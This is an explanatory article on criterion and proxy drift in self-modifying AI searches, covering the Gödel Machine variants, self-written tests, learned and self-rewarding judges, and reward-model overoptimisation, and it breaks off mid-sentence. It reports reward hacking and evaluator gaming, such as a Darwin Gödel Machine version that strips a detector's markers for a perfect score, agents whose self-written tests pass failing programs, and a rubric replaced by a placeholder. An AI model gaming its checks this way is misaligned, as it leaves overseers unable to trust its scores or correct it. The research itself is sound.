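# Proxy and Criterion Drift During Iterated Self-Modification

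## What does it mean for a self-modifying system to have improved?

A self-modifying AI system changes parts of itself, such as its code, prompts, tools or neural network weights, and keeps the changes that seem to help. Engineers usually set this up as a search in which the system produces many versions of itself, a test scores each one, and high-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes. Scores generally rise over such a run, but they show improvement only if they mean the same thing throughout. If the tests, the judge or the rule for keeping modifications changes during the run, the search has undergone *criterion drift*, and scores from the beginning and end are no longer directly comparable. In *proxy drift*, which is harder to notice, the test stays the same, but changes in the versions or their surroundings make it track the quality people care about more or less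 closely than before.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe a present-day agent as a foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on broad data, paired with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In a self-improvement step, the agent runs on some tasks, the run produces a signal such as a test result or a critique, and an update rule uses that signal to make a lasting change to the model or the scaffold. This definition doesn't require the new agent to be better than the old one, so somebody has to supply a way of judging whether it is. For EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving heuristics, this fell to the user, who, according to Ren and colleagues, interpreted the program's output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand.

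### One turn of the loop

Recent systems automate the user's part. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, for example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a coding agent modify its own source code. The agent gives a software problem to a language model, which acts on a code repository through two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model stays frozen while the Python code around it changes from version to version.

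In each turn of the loop, a parent agent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark problems and proposes one feature to add. It then receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own repository, and the edited copy is a new version. One such change let the file tool, which could previously only show or overwrite whole files, show selected lines and replace selected strings.

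Zhang and colleagues then test the new version on ten tasks from a benchmark (a standard set of problems with a fixed way of checking the answers), mainly to see whether it can still edit code at all. Versions that pass get 50 more tasks. In the experiments on SWE-bench, where each problem requires a change to an existing Python project, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far gets another 140. A version's score is the share of tasks it solves.

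The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) then keeps any new version that compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. About half of the versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. The DGM stores the versions it keeps in an archive with their scores, and picks the next parent from the whole archive. A version is more likely to be picked if it has a higher score and fewer existing children. Most of the selection therefore happens at the choice of parent, where weak versions are seldom picked.

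A version that scores worse than its parent can sometimes lead to a better one. In a search by Zhang and colleagues, the best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that had each scored worse than their parents. It solved 50.0% of the tasks after 80 iterations, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. When they always chose the top scorer as the parent, the search reached only 39.7%.

### What a score refers to

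A few terms help explain what those percentages establish. The *target* is the quality that the people running the search want to increase. For Zhang and colleagues, it is general coding ability and, through it, the system's ability to keep improving itself. Nobody can measure this quality directly, so the search uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, which here is the share of benchmark tasks solved. The *evaluator* produces the score. It is a test suite here, but in other systems it can be a language model or a person. The *acceptance rule* determines, based on the scores, whether a modification is kept or discarded. The *criterion* is everything that determines what a score means and what the search accepts: the objective, the evaluator, the tasks, the test conditions and the acceptance rule.

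Write V_k(a) for the score of version a under criterion k. For a pass rate, the definition of utility that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use for coding agents carries over directly:

V_k(a) = E[ r_k(a, t) ]

Here t ranges over the tasks of criterion k, and r_k(a, t) is 1 if version a solves task t under the conditions of k and 0 otherwise. A search can only estimate the expected value of r_k(a, t) from the fraction of tasks solved in a finite number of attempts. For a version that solves about half its tasks, the standard error of that fraction is about 6.5 percentage points with 60 tasks and 3.5 with 200.

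"Version b is better than version a" then means V_k(b) > V_k(a), with the same k on both sides. If b scores 50% on one benchmark and a scores 40% on another, the ten-point difference might come from a better version, an easier benchmark, or both.

Zhang and colleagues report enough numbers to show how much depends on k. They ran one search on SWE-bench and another on Polyglot, a benchmark with programming tasks in several languages, and then tried the best agent from each search on the other benchmark. With versions as rows and criteria as columns, the results form a small *cross-scoring table*:

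| Version | Score on SWE-bench | Score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent from the SWE-bench search | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Best agent from the Polyglot search | 24.5% | 30.7% |

Scores on the same benchmark can be soundly compared. Both evolved agents beat the initial one on both benchmarks, which is fair evidence that the searches found something more general than tricks for one benchmark, although one of the margins is small (24.5% against 20.0%). Which evolved agent is better depends on the benchmark chosen. One leads by 25.5 points on SWE-bench, while the other leads by 1.8 points on Polyglot, which is well within the noise.

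Comparing scores across columns doesn't show whether one version is better than another. The same initial agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.2% on Polyglot, but both the tasks and the language models differed. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and on o3-mini for Polyglot, so the language model is one of the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without further self-modification.

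Smaller differences in k matter too. During the search, the best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on a subset of 50 tasks, but it scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of that gap is probably due to selection, because the search picked this agent for doing well on those 50 tasks. Polyglot's public leaderboard lets an agent see test feedback once before it tries again, while Zhang and colleagues allow no feedback. They tested Aider, a coding agent built by human developers, on the same subsets of tasks to compare it with their agents.

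A shared k makes two scores comparable, but the higher score may not indicate more of the target quality. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that gains on coding benchmarks indicate better coding and hence better self-modification, though a better coder may not be better at improving coders. They also warn that if a benchmark omits safety or robustness, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations, and they treat benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient evidence of progress.

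### Three machines with a fixed criterion

The DGM takes its name from a theoretical design in which acceptance rests on proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that acts in an environment while it searches for proofs about itself. Its axioms cover its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. When the search turns up a candidate rewrite, the machine carries it out only after proving that

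u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving an inequality of the form V_k(b) > V_k(a), with the same utility function u on both sides. The right-hand side includes every alternative the machine might find later, so a rewrite that passes is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, relative to the given u and assuming the axioms are consistent. The machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove, and Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to a real system. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps the self-rewriting but replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

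Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, keep the benchmark and change the choice of parent. They object that a high-scoring agent may have unproductive descendants while a modest one founds a lineage that goes much further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore rates an agent by its clade, the biologists' word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If S and F are the numbers of tasks that the members of the clade of a have passed and failed between them, the rating is

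CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

where CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose an agent passed 20 of 60 tasks and its two children passed 30 and 40 of 60. The agent's own pass rate is 33%, but its clade has passed 90 of 180, so its rating is 50%. To choose a parent, the HGM draws a plausible success rate for each agent from a probability distribution that reflects its clade's record, and takes the agent with the highest draw. This favours strong clades and still gives thinly tested ones a chance. The HGM also decides at each step whether to create a new version or to try an existing one on one more task, whereas the DGM tests every new version at once.

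Wang and colleagues started both methods from the same agent, which solved 40% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset, and gave each method 800 task evaluations. The HGM's final agent solved 56.7% and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computation was much clearer, with 517 allocated processor-hours for the HGM and 1,231 for the DGM.

The pooled rating adds up passes from different versions at different points in the search, which makes sense only if a late pass counts the same as an early one. Wang and colleagues assume this in their theoretical analysis. For any agent and task, they take the expected outcome to be independent of when the evaluation happens and what happened before it. In the notation above, k is constant over time.

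*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) points out that the criterion stays fixed outside the loop in both the DGM and the HGM. An agent may rewrite its tools and its way of working, but every version faces the same benchmark. By contrast, the Gödel machine's utility function, u, is part of its own modifiable software. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change u if the new function is provably better according to the current one. Until the machine finds such a proof, u stays as the designers wrote it.

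Because k is fixed, all versions can be ranked on one scale, apart from sampling noise, and old scores in the archive remain comparable with new ones. Successors have kept this property while making more of the loop modifiable. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the DGM generates its self-improvement instructions with a fixed, handcrafted mechanism suited only to coding, and makes that mechanism modifiable too. Liu and colleagues let an agent learn from several of its own attempts at once, or from an agent in another lineage. Both approaches still use an external standard of success.

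### Why people want to change the criterion

A fixed benchmark becomes less useful for measuring improvement as scores approach 100%. In 2025 the best DGM agent solved 30.7% of Polyglot. In August 2026 Liu and colleagues reported a search that raised a small open model's score from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the code the search produced reached 96.9% when they paired it with a stronger model. These results come from different language models, so they do not measure how much the search methods have improved. On the full set of 225 problems, 96.9% leaves about seven unsolved, so no later version can gain more than 3.1 points, however much better it is.

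The search can stall before it reaches the ceiling. In an essay on their work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their long searches under a fixed evaluator stalled because every candidate looked about the same once the population was strong enough.

Other tasks have no benchmark. No test suite can establish that a scientific paper is well written or that a new proof deserves full marks. But there are collections of human verdicts on papers and human grades for proofs, and an automatic judge can be checked against them. The people running the search therefore build such a judge and use it to score the systems that write the papers or proofs. A judge that was good enough for early versions of a system may be inadequate for later ones, which is a reason to want a better judge partway through the search.

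Evaluators can also be wrong. Iacob and colleagues found that language-model reviewers in their set-up accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, so a search that relied on such a reviewer would reward writers partly because of the reviewer's bias. Wang and colleagues tested their best agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench-Live, because language models might already have seen SWE-bench problems in training. A test suite may also check too little. Iacob and colleagues observe that DeepSWE, a benchmark with rewritten tasks that models cannot have memorised, favours GPT-5.5, while FrontierCode, which measures whether a project could merge the code, favours Claude.

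Someone who discovers a fault of this kind halfway through a search must either keep the evaluator or replace it. Keeping it allows comparison with earlier versions, but under a criterion that no longer deserves trust. A replacement would provide a better criterion, but no version in the archive would have a score under it yet. Iacob and colleagues chose replacement, so their Red Queen Gödel Machine can change its evaluators at set points during the search.

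## How do the evaluator and the acceptance rule come to change?

A planned replacement, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, is the most visible way for a criterion to change during a search. A criterion can also change because the system edits its own tests, someone retrains or updates the judge, the judge and the agent are the same neural network, the tasks or limits shift, or the people in charge change their minds. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric (written grading rules) or tests, and 8 of these report no fixed external reference to govern the changes. The counts are approximate because a language model proposed the classifications and people reviewed only some of them.

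### The system edits its own tests

A coding agent can write tests alongside its own code, as programmers do. This is convenient because nobody can rewrite a full specification after every edit, but it also gives the agent control over both the code and its tests.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied this arrangement with programs that play Atari games. Each run started from a weak program and an initial set of tests. Over ten rounds, a language model read the code, the test results and earlier feedback, and then edited one file containing the playing program and another containing the tests. Write π′ for the new program and T′ for the new tests. The score that the agent saw was

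r = V_T′(π′)

The tests are part of the criterion, so the criterion could change in every round. Each program in a log of these scores is scored on its own tests, so comparing the scores means comparing results from tests that may differ.

Guo and colleagues also measured how well each final program played over 30 complete episodes under altered game dynamics, such as actions that sometimes repeated. The agent never saw this evaluation, and the results did not affect which edits were accepted.

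All 35 final programs, one for each pairing of seven language models and five games, scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 played worse than a random player. In Pong, six of the seven models ended with a program that scored −21, the lowest possible result, even though these programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on their own tests. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on their own tests in all five games, including Seaquest, where its program scored 0 in the game itself and random play scores about 68.

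Some agents never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on the game Breakout with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%. Part of the gap between the two measures may come from the altered dynamics, which even a careful agent could not have tested for. The agent's tests would still be a poor predictor of performance in deployment, but that part of the gap wouldn't show that the agent had made them easier.

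Guo and colleagues then tried several rules for accepting an edit. The table gives the mean final Breakout score in the hidden evaluation over three runs, with the score on the agent's own tests in parentheses.

| Rule for accepting an edit | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.0 (0.94) | 7.9 (0.91) | 7.4 (1.00) |
| Tests may only become stricter | 4.5 (0.95) | 8.4 (0.89) | 7.2 (0.96) |
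| Program must beat a trivial baseline | 3.0 (0.98) | 8.1 (0.78) | 5.4 (1.00) |
| Agent's own tests decide, with rollback | 6.8 (1.00) | 13.4 (1.00) | 7.2 (1.00) |
| Sealed external audit | 14.4 (0.98) | 30.0 (1.00) | 15.2 (1.00) |

Requiring stricter tests didn't help much, because an agent can write many demanding tests for situations that rarely matter. A program that is worse than the current one can also easily beat a trivial baseline.

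The sealed audit compares the new program directly with the current one on hidden game instances. These instances are separate from the final hidden evaluation. If the current program scores b and the new one scores c, the system keeps the new one when

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

where δ_min and ρ set how much apparent decline the rule tolerates. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the edit. After a rejection, both the program and its tests return to their previous state.

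The sealed audit gave a higher final score than no protection for all six models in the Breakout comparison. Revealing the audit's scores after rejections gave no benefit. With Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the mean was 12.7 instead of 35.1, although the 35.1 came from three runs that varied widely.

These comparisons didn't give every rule the same number of proposed edits. In a smaller experiment that did, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with rollback based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Most of the gain came without an external audit, which weakens the case that the audit's independence was decisive. The audit is also a proxy, and in one run it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its hidden evaluation score had dropped from 17.6 to 13.8.

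There is a more general limit on rules that use only what the agent can see. Let α be the probability of rejecting a good edit and β the probability of accepting a harmful one. Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

where P₊ and P₋ describe the visible evidence after good and harmful edits, and TV is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. If that difference is at most 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The result doesn't mean that self-written tests are always useless. It means that no clever acceptance rule can make up for tests whose results look much the same either way.

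A system can also change its score without touching the test code. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the experimenters used an automatic detector to score versions on how well they avoided a particular fault. One version got a perfect score by removing markers that the detector relied on, without fixing the fault.

When an agent edits its tests, the revision that changes the program also changes the test file. A reviewer can then run the old tests on the new program and the new tests on the old program to see which change moved the score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine case, comparing test files would have found nothing, because the change was in the input that the version gave the detector. Finding that change requires the raw records of the run as well as the test code.

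### Someone retrains or replaces a learned judge

When a search relies on a learned judge, the judge is trained on the outputs that existed at the time. As the system changes, people may have to collect new verdicts and retrain the judge.

Retraining the evaluator is common practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with higher predicted reward. If this training goes too far against a fixed reward model, the language model starts to exploit the reward model's errors. In iterated RLHF, engineers therefore retrain the reward model between rounds on fresh comparisons of the latest answers.

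Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied the effect in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They used a simulation in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences, so they could check every round against the same standard. The language models tended to exploit the reward model less over the rounds as the retrained reward models came closer to the gold one, but the gains also became smaller. When training continued from a badly overoptimised language model, the model often failed to recover.

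Retraining mostly improved the evaluator in this experiment. But the rewards from the first and third rounds came from different models, and only the gold model scored the rounds on the same scale. When real people provide the feedback, there is no gold model.

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and built the evaluator during the search. Their agents create, revise and retire their own skills, which are reusable procedures for doing a task. A second loop does the same for the metric that scores the results. The metric combines small detectors that each detect one kind of drawback, so people can inspect it more easily than a single opaque judge.

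The metric loop searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items, and it favours consensus on unlabelled outputs. A separate anchor, which the loop never reads, is used to audit the result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the method on writing code, turning questions into database queries, and writing reports. They chose these tasks because they could also run the skill loop on them with correct answers or the best available rubric. On held-out tasks, using the evolved metric produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that using the correct answers or rubric did.

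When the safeguards based on the anchors were removed, the metric collapsed into what the paper calls a vacuous detector, which can keep producing favourable verdicts that no longer separate good outputs from bad ones. A likely reason is that detectors can agree on unlabelled outputs quite easily if none of them reports a drawback. Removing the procedure for creating and retiring detectors did not cause the collapse, so the anchors seem to have been the essential part.

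The anchors didn't prevent every failure. In the report-writing task, the evolved skills began to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and a single detector fixed it. Another judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

An evaluator sometimes changes without anyone planning it, because many evaluators run on commercial language models that the supplier may update. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that model updates have changed evaluators' severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and recommends recalibrating against human grades after each update.

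Keeping the written rules constant does not prevent this kind of change. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a language model graded exams that students took as conversations with a chatbot. A judge from a different model family then regraded 40 of the transcripts under the same rubric and grading rules. Its grades matched the original grades exactly in only 35% of cases, though 80% were within one level. The original evaluator was at the lenient end.

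A search that swapped one of these judges for the other would record a sudden drop in quality with no change in the students' answers. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes the general problem in tests of data-analysis agents, where a grade depends on both whether the agent was right and whether the grader can recognise that. Developers who don't separate the two may work on the agent when the fault is in the grader, or the reverse.

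The log must therefore include an exact identifier for the judge as well as the score. *DUET* (2026), a method in which a problem-solving agent and its grader both change each round, stores the old and new versions of both, along with the outputs, scores and written feedback. With such a record, the current judge can regrade a few old outputs. If the new scores differ from the old ones by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the judge has changed.

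### One network acts as both judge and agent

The judge can also change as a side effect of training the agent. Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the best-known example in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). A language model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them itself according to written instructions. Training makes the model more likely to produce the answers it graded highly, and the updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

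The judge was meant to improve together with the agent, unlike a separate reward model that stays frozen. But the evaluator can also get worse without anyone editing it, because the weights used to interpret the grading instructions can change while the instructions stay the same.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a loop of this type on grade-school math problems. For each training question, the model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers and judged them without seeing the correct one. It then trained on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou kept the answer key for a separate set of 1,319 test questions hidden from both the judge and the training process.

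The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. How the first figure arises is easiest to see from the identity

pass rate = A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR

where A is the share of correct answers, TPR is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. At the start, 21% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted 96% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. This gives 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or about 72%. After training it accepted around 91% of the wrong answers, so its verdict carried very little information.

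Zhou froze the original judge and had it assess wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its rate of false acceptance rose from 65% to 89%. Since this judge had not changed, the rise came from changes in the answers, not from the shared weights making the model a more lenient judge. By the definitions used here, this is mainly proxy drift, and freezing the judge would not have prevented it.

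Training also raised the share of the model's wrong answers that other judges accepted, from 48% to 57% for a judge from the Llama family and from 76% to 92% for one from the Gemma family. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answer instead of for the judge's approval. Accuracy then rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate, so the reward caused the inflation, not the training method.

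When the prompt asked the judge to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. Zhou also used a version of this procedure as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the candidate. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, though accuracy stayed flat. The method works only if the judge can solve the problems and the answers are easy to match.

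Zhou deliberately created conditions that favoured this failure by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning, which lowered its accuracy and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed 1 − A, where A is accuracy. With reasoning allowed, accuracy on a related set of problems was 84%, and the gap was only about nine points. Systems that work near the limit of their ability are therefore more exposed to this failure than systems that already get most answers right. In a repetition with a Gemma model as both agent and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation.

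Researchers can tell whether the judge or the answers changed if they store the answers and copies of the judge, but not from pass rates alone. If today's judge accepts more of the first round's answers than the original judge did, the criterion has drifted. If the original judge accepts more wrong answers from today's model than from the first one, the agent has found weaknesses the original judge already had. Both can happen in the same run, so both checks are worth doing.

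### The tasks, limits or threshold change

A search can keep the same judge and still change its criterion by giving the judge different tasks. *GrowLoop* (2026), a method for evaluating conversations, is designed to do this. A rubric developed on a fixed set of cases eventually stops improving and misses problems absent from those cases. GrowLoop therefore adds and retires cases, and it uses disagreements on the cases to revise the rubric.

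Suppose a version handles 60 of 100 cases correctly. The evaluators retire 20 cases that it gets right and add 20 difficult ones, of which it gets 5 right. Its score falls from 60% to 45%, although nobody has changed the version. If they had instead kept all 100 cases and added easier ones, the same version would have appeared to improve.

GrowLoop stores each rubric and its case set as a numbered pair, and logs the scores on each rubric dimension, the model rankings and the disagreements. These records make it possible to trace a score to the rubric and cases that produced it, which an average score and a date alone would not allow.

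The choice of rubric can also depend on the systems under test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a rubric for emotional-support conversations that went from nine dimensions to seven and then to eleven. The selection favoured dimensions on which models differed, and some of those models were also under evaluation. The authors acknowledge that this might have tuned the rubric to differences that current models happen to have, and they offer several checks against it.

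The effects of changing the tasks can outlast the change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave the self-modifying Hyperagents system a contaminated benchmark. Some tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, and the system responded by adding an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited it and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Someone who restores the original tasks therefore also needs to examine the versions kept in the meantime.

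Time and computing limits are also part of the criterion. In one of Zhou's experiments, language models judged computer programs, and a judgment that exceeded its output limit counted as a rejection, which happened in up to 12.5% of cases. A higher limit could have changed those verdicts with no change to the programs. In a related experiment, judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many programs under strict instructions and accepted too many from the same pool of 1,920 under lenient ones.

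The acceptance threshold, by contrast, can change without affecting any score. In the rule that Guo and colleagues used for their sealed audit, a tolerance ρ sets how far a new version may score below the current one. If the current version scores 14 and a new one scores 12, a ρ of 0.1 requires at least 12.6, so the system rejects the new version. A ρ of 0.2 requires only 11.2, so the system keeps it. All the scores remain comparable, but the search follows a different path.

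In the log, a looser threshold appears as a jump in the share of accepted modifications without a matching change in the scores. A different time limit is more likely to change the number of unfinished attempts. Both are easy to miss if the log records only the best score in each round, so it needs to include the settings for every evaluation.

### The overseers revise what they want

People often find out what they want by looking at outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Nine practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria for judging a language model's outputs, asked for human grades, and looked for automatic checks that matched those grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret old ones. The researchers called this *criteria drift*.

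Two grades from the same person may therefore reflect different standards, and an automatic judge trained on both would learn a mixture of the two. Nine participants are too few to tell how common the problem is, and they weren't supervising a self-modifying system. Still, a search that keeps producing unfamiliar outputs will probably give its overseers more occasions to revise their standards than an ordinary product would.

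Graders can apply different standards even under a written policy. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, the authors graded ten exam transcripts, agreeing exactly on six and differing by two grade levels on one. This was partly because the stated policy based the overall grade on the weakest portion of the exam, while averaging the portions gave a different result. Applying one method consistently removed half of the disagreement. The rest came from how strictly each author credited knowledge a student showed without prompting.

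*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the people whose judgment matters write the categories themselves and apply them independently to new cases. Their disagreements can reveal missing rules or cases where a grader should be allowed to abstain. They then revise the rubric until they agree well enough for the decision at hand.

When overseers revise the rubric, they improve the criterion but also change it, so the old labels may no longer match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that every review record include the grader version, the rubric version, the threshold, the model's output and the human label. Without the rubric version, a revision by the overseers looks like a change in output quality. People may also revise their standards without writing anything down, in which case no version number will change. Asking them to regrade a few old outputs without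 seeing their earlier grades can reveal this.

### Authorised and unauthorised changes

A change to a criterion is *authorised* if the people responsible for the search approved it, either directly or through a procedure they set up. Otherwise it is *unauthorised*. Both kinds of change can make results from before and after the change equally impossible to compare.

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators correcting their own measurements. When they assessed the full text of 20 reports, a summary score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share of reports that passed a check for internal conflicts fell from 90% to 5%. The reports had not changed, and the new figures were presumably closer to the truth. But if a better version of the system had been introduced at the same time, the correction could have hidden its improvement.

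Some changes to a judge need more authority than others. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* separates improvements in how a judge applies a standard from changes to the standard itself. Better prompts or examples can help a judge apply the existing criteria. Reweighting the criteria so that the totals match human scores changes what counts as a good answer, and the examiner has to review and adopt the new weights. Pu and colleagues likewise hold that revisions to a system's behavioural requirements need authorisation. Both kinds of change can affect scores, so old versions should be re-evaluated even after a prompt improvement that looks harmless.

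The Darwin Gödel Machine version that removed the detector's markers made an unauthorised change. It defeated the detector that the people running the experiment wanted to determine the score, which is a failure of control as well as measurement. When a supplier updates a judge unannounced, the people running the search haven't authorised that change either, although their own system didn't make it.

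The agents in the Atari experiments are a less obvious case. Guo and colleagues had asked them to edit their tests, so the agents broke no rule by doing it. The tests became unreliable because the procedure let the agents change the criterion used to evaluate them and, in the unprotected runs, required no independent approval of the result. A search for cheating in such a run could therefore miss the problem.

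Scores alone are not enough to tell whether a change to the criterion was authorised, since either kind of change could cause the same drop from 0.92 to 0.79. The log must also record who approved each change and why, and the system must not be able to edit that record.

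## Can an unchanged evaluator stop measuring the same thing?

People validate an evaluator on the outputs they have when they build it. A search then produces new kinds of outputs, which the evaluator may judge less reliably even though its code, data and weights haven't changed. This is proxy drift, and Zhou's frozen judge on the math problems is an example.

T(a) is how much of the target quality version a has. With k fixed, differences in V_k can still become better or worse at predicting differences in T among the versions the search is comparing at the time. For example, a test that separates working programs from broken ones may be useless for choosing between two working programs.

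### How scores and the target come apart

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It covers several mechanisms, which need different remedies.

The mildest is selection on noise. Suppose a score s is the true quality plus an independent random error that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true quality of something with that score, which in this case becomes

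E[T | s] = mean + (s − mean) × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error))

On a 60-task test, the error has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the true pass rates of the versions in an archive have a standard deviation of 10 points, a version that scores 10 points above average has an expected true pass rate about 7 points above average. Later in the search, the versions may be more alike, and the standard deviation of their true pass rates may fall to 3 points. The same 10-point lead then indicates an expected true lead of less than 2 points, although neither the test nor its error has changed. Using more tasks would reduce the error. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a higher expected pass rate, so noise alone makes gains look too large but doesn't turn them into losses.

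Losses can occur when the search reaches answers for which the proxy no longer tracks the target. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to reward length because the longer answers in its training data were always better. The search then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Testing the reward model on more answers like those in its training data would not reveal the fault, because longer answers are better there. Length can also mislead at ordinary lengths if informative answers tend to be long, because padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative.

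A system can also exploit errors in the evaluator. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop in which a language model rewrote the instructions of an automatic code reviewer to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The reviewer then wrote prose with no ratings, and the test software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the reviewer's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the placeholder. The system need not have intended to cheat, because a search that tries many changes and keeps the best-scoring ones will find such errors if they are within reach.

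The harm from an imperfect evaluator depends on whether its errors favour the outputs that the search is likely to produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy overstating every output by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no damage.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation against a fixed proxy can go before it does harm. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a gold reward model instead, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later did. They had this 6-billion-parameter model compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

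The experiments used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Under both methods, the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the distribution of answers from the original one. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The gain in gold reward, R, followed

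R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. The α term gives the initial gain, and the β term describes how the gain erodes. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit to data they already had.

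Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their reliability eroded more slowly. A larger language model, however, reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. That comparison is weak evidence about more capable systems, because it involved only two sizes and they thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

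*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

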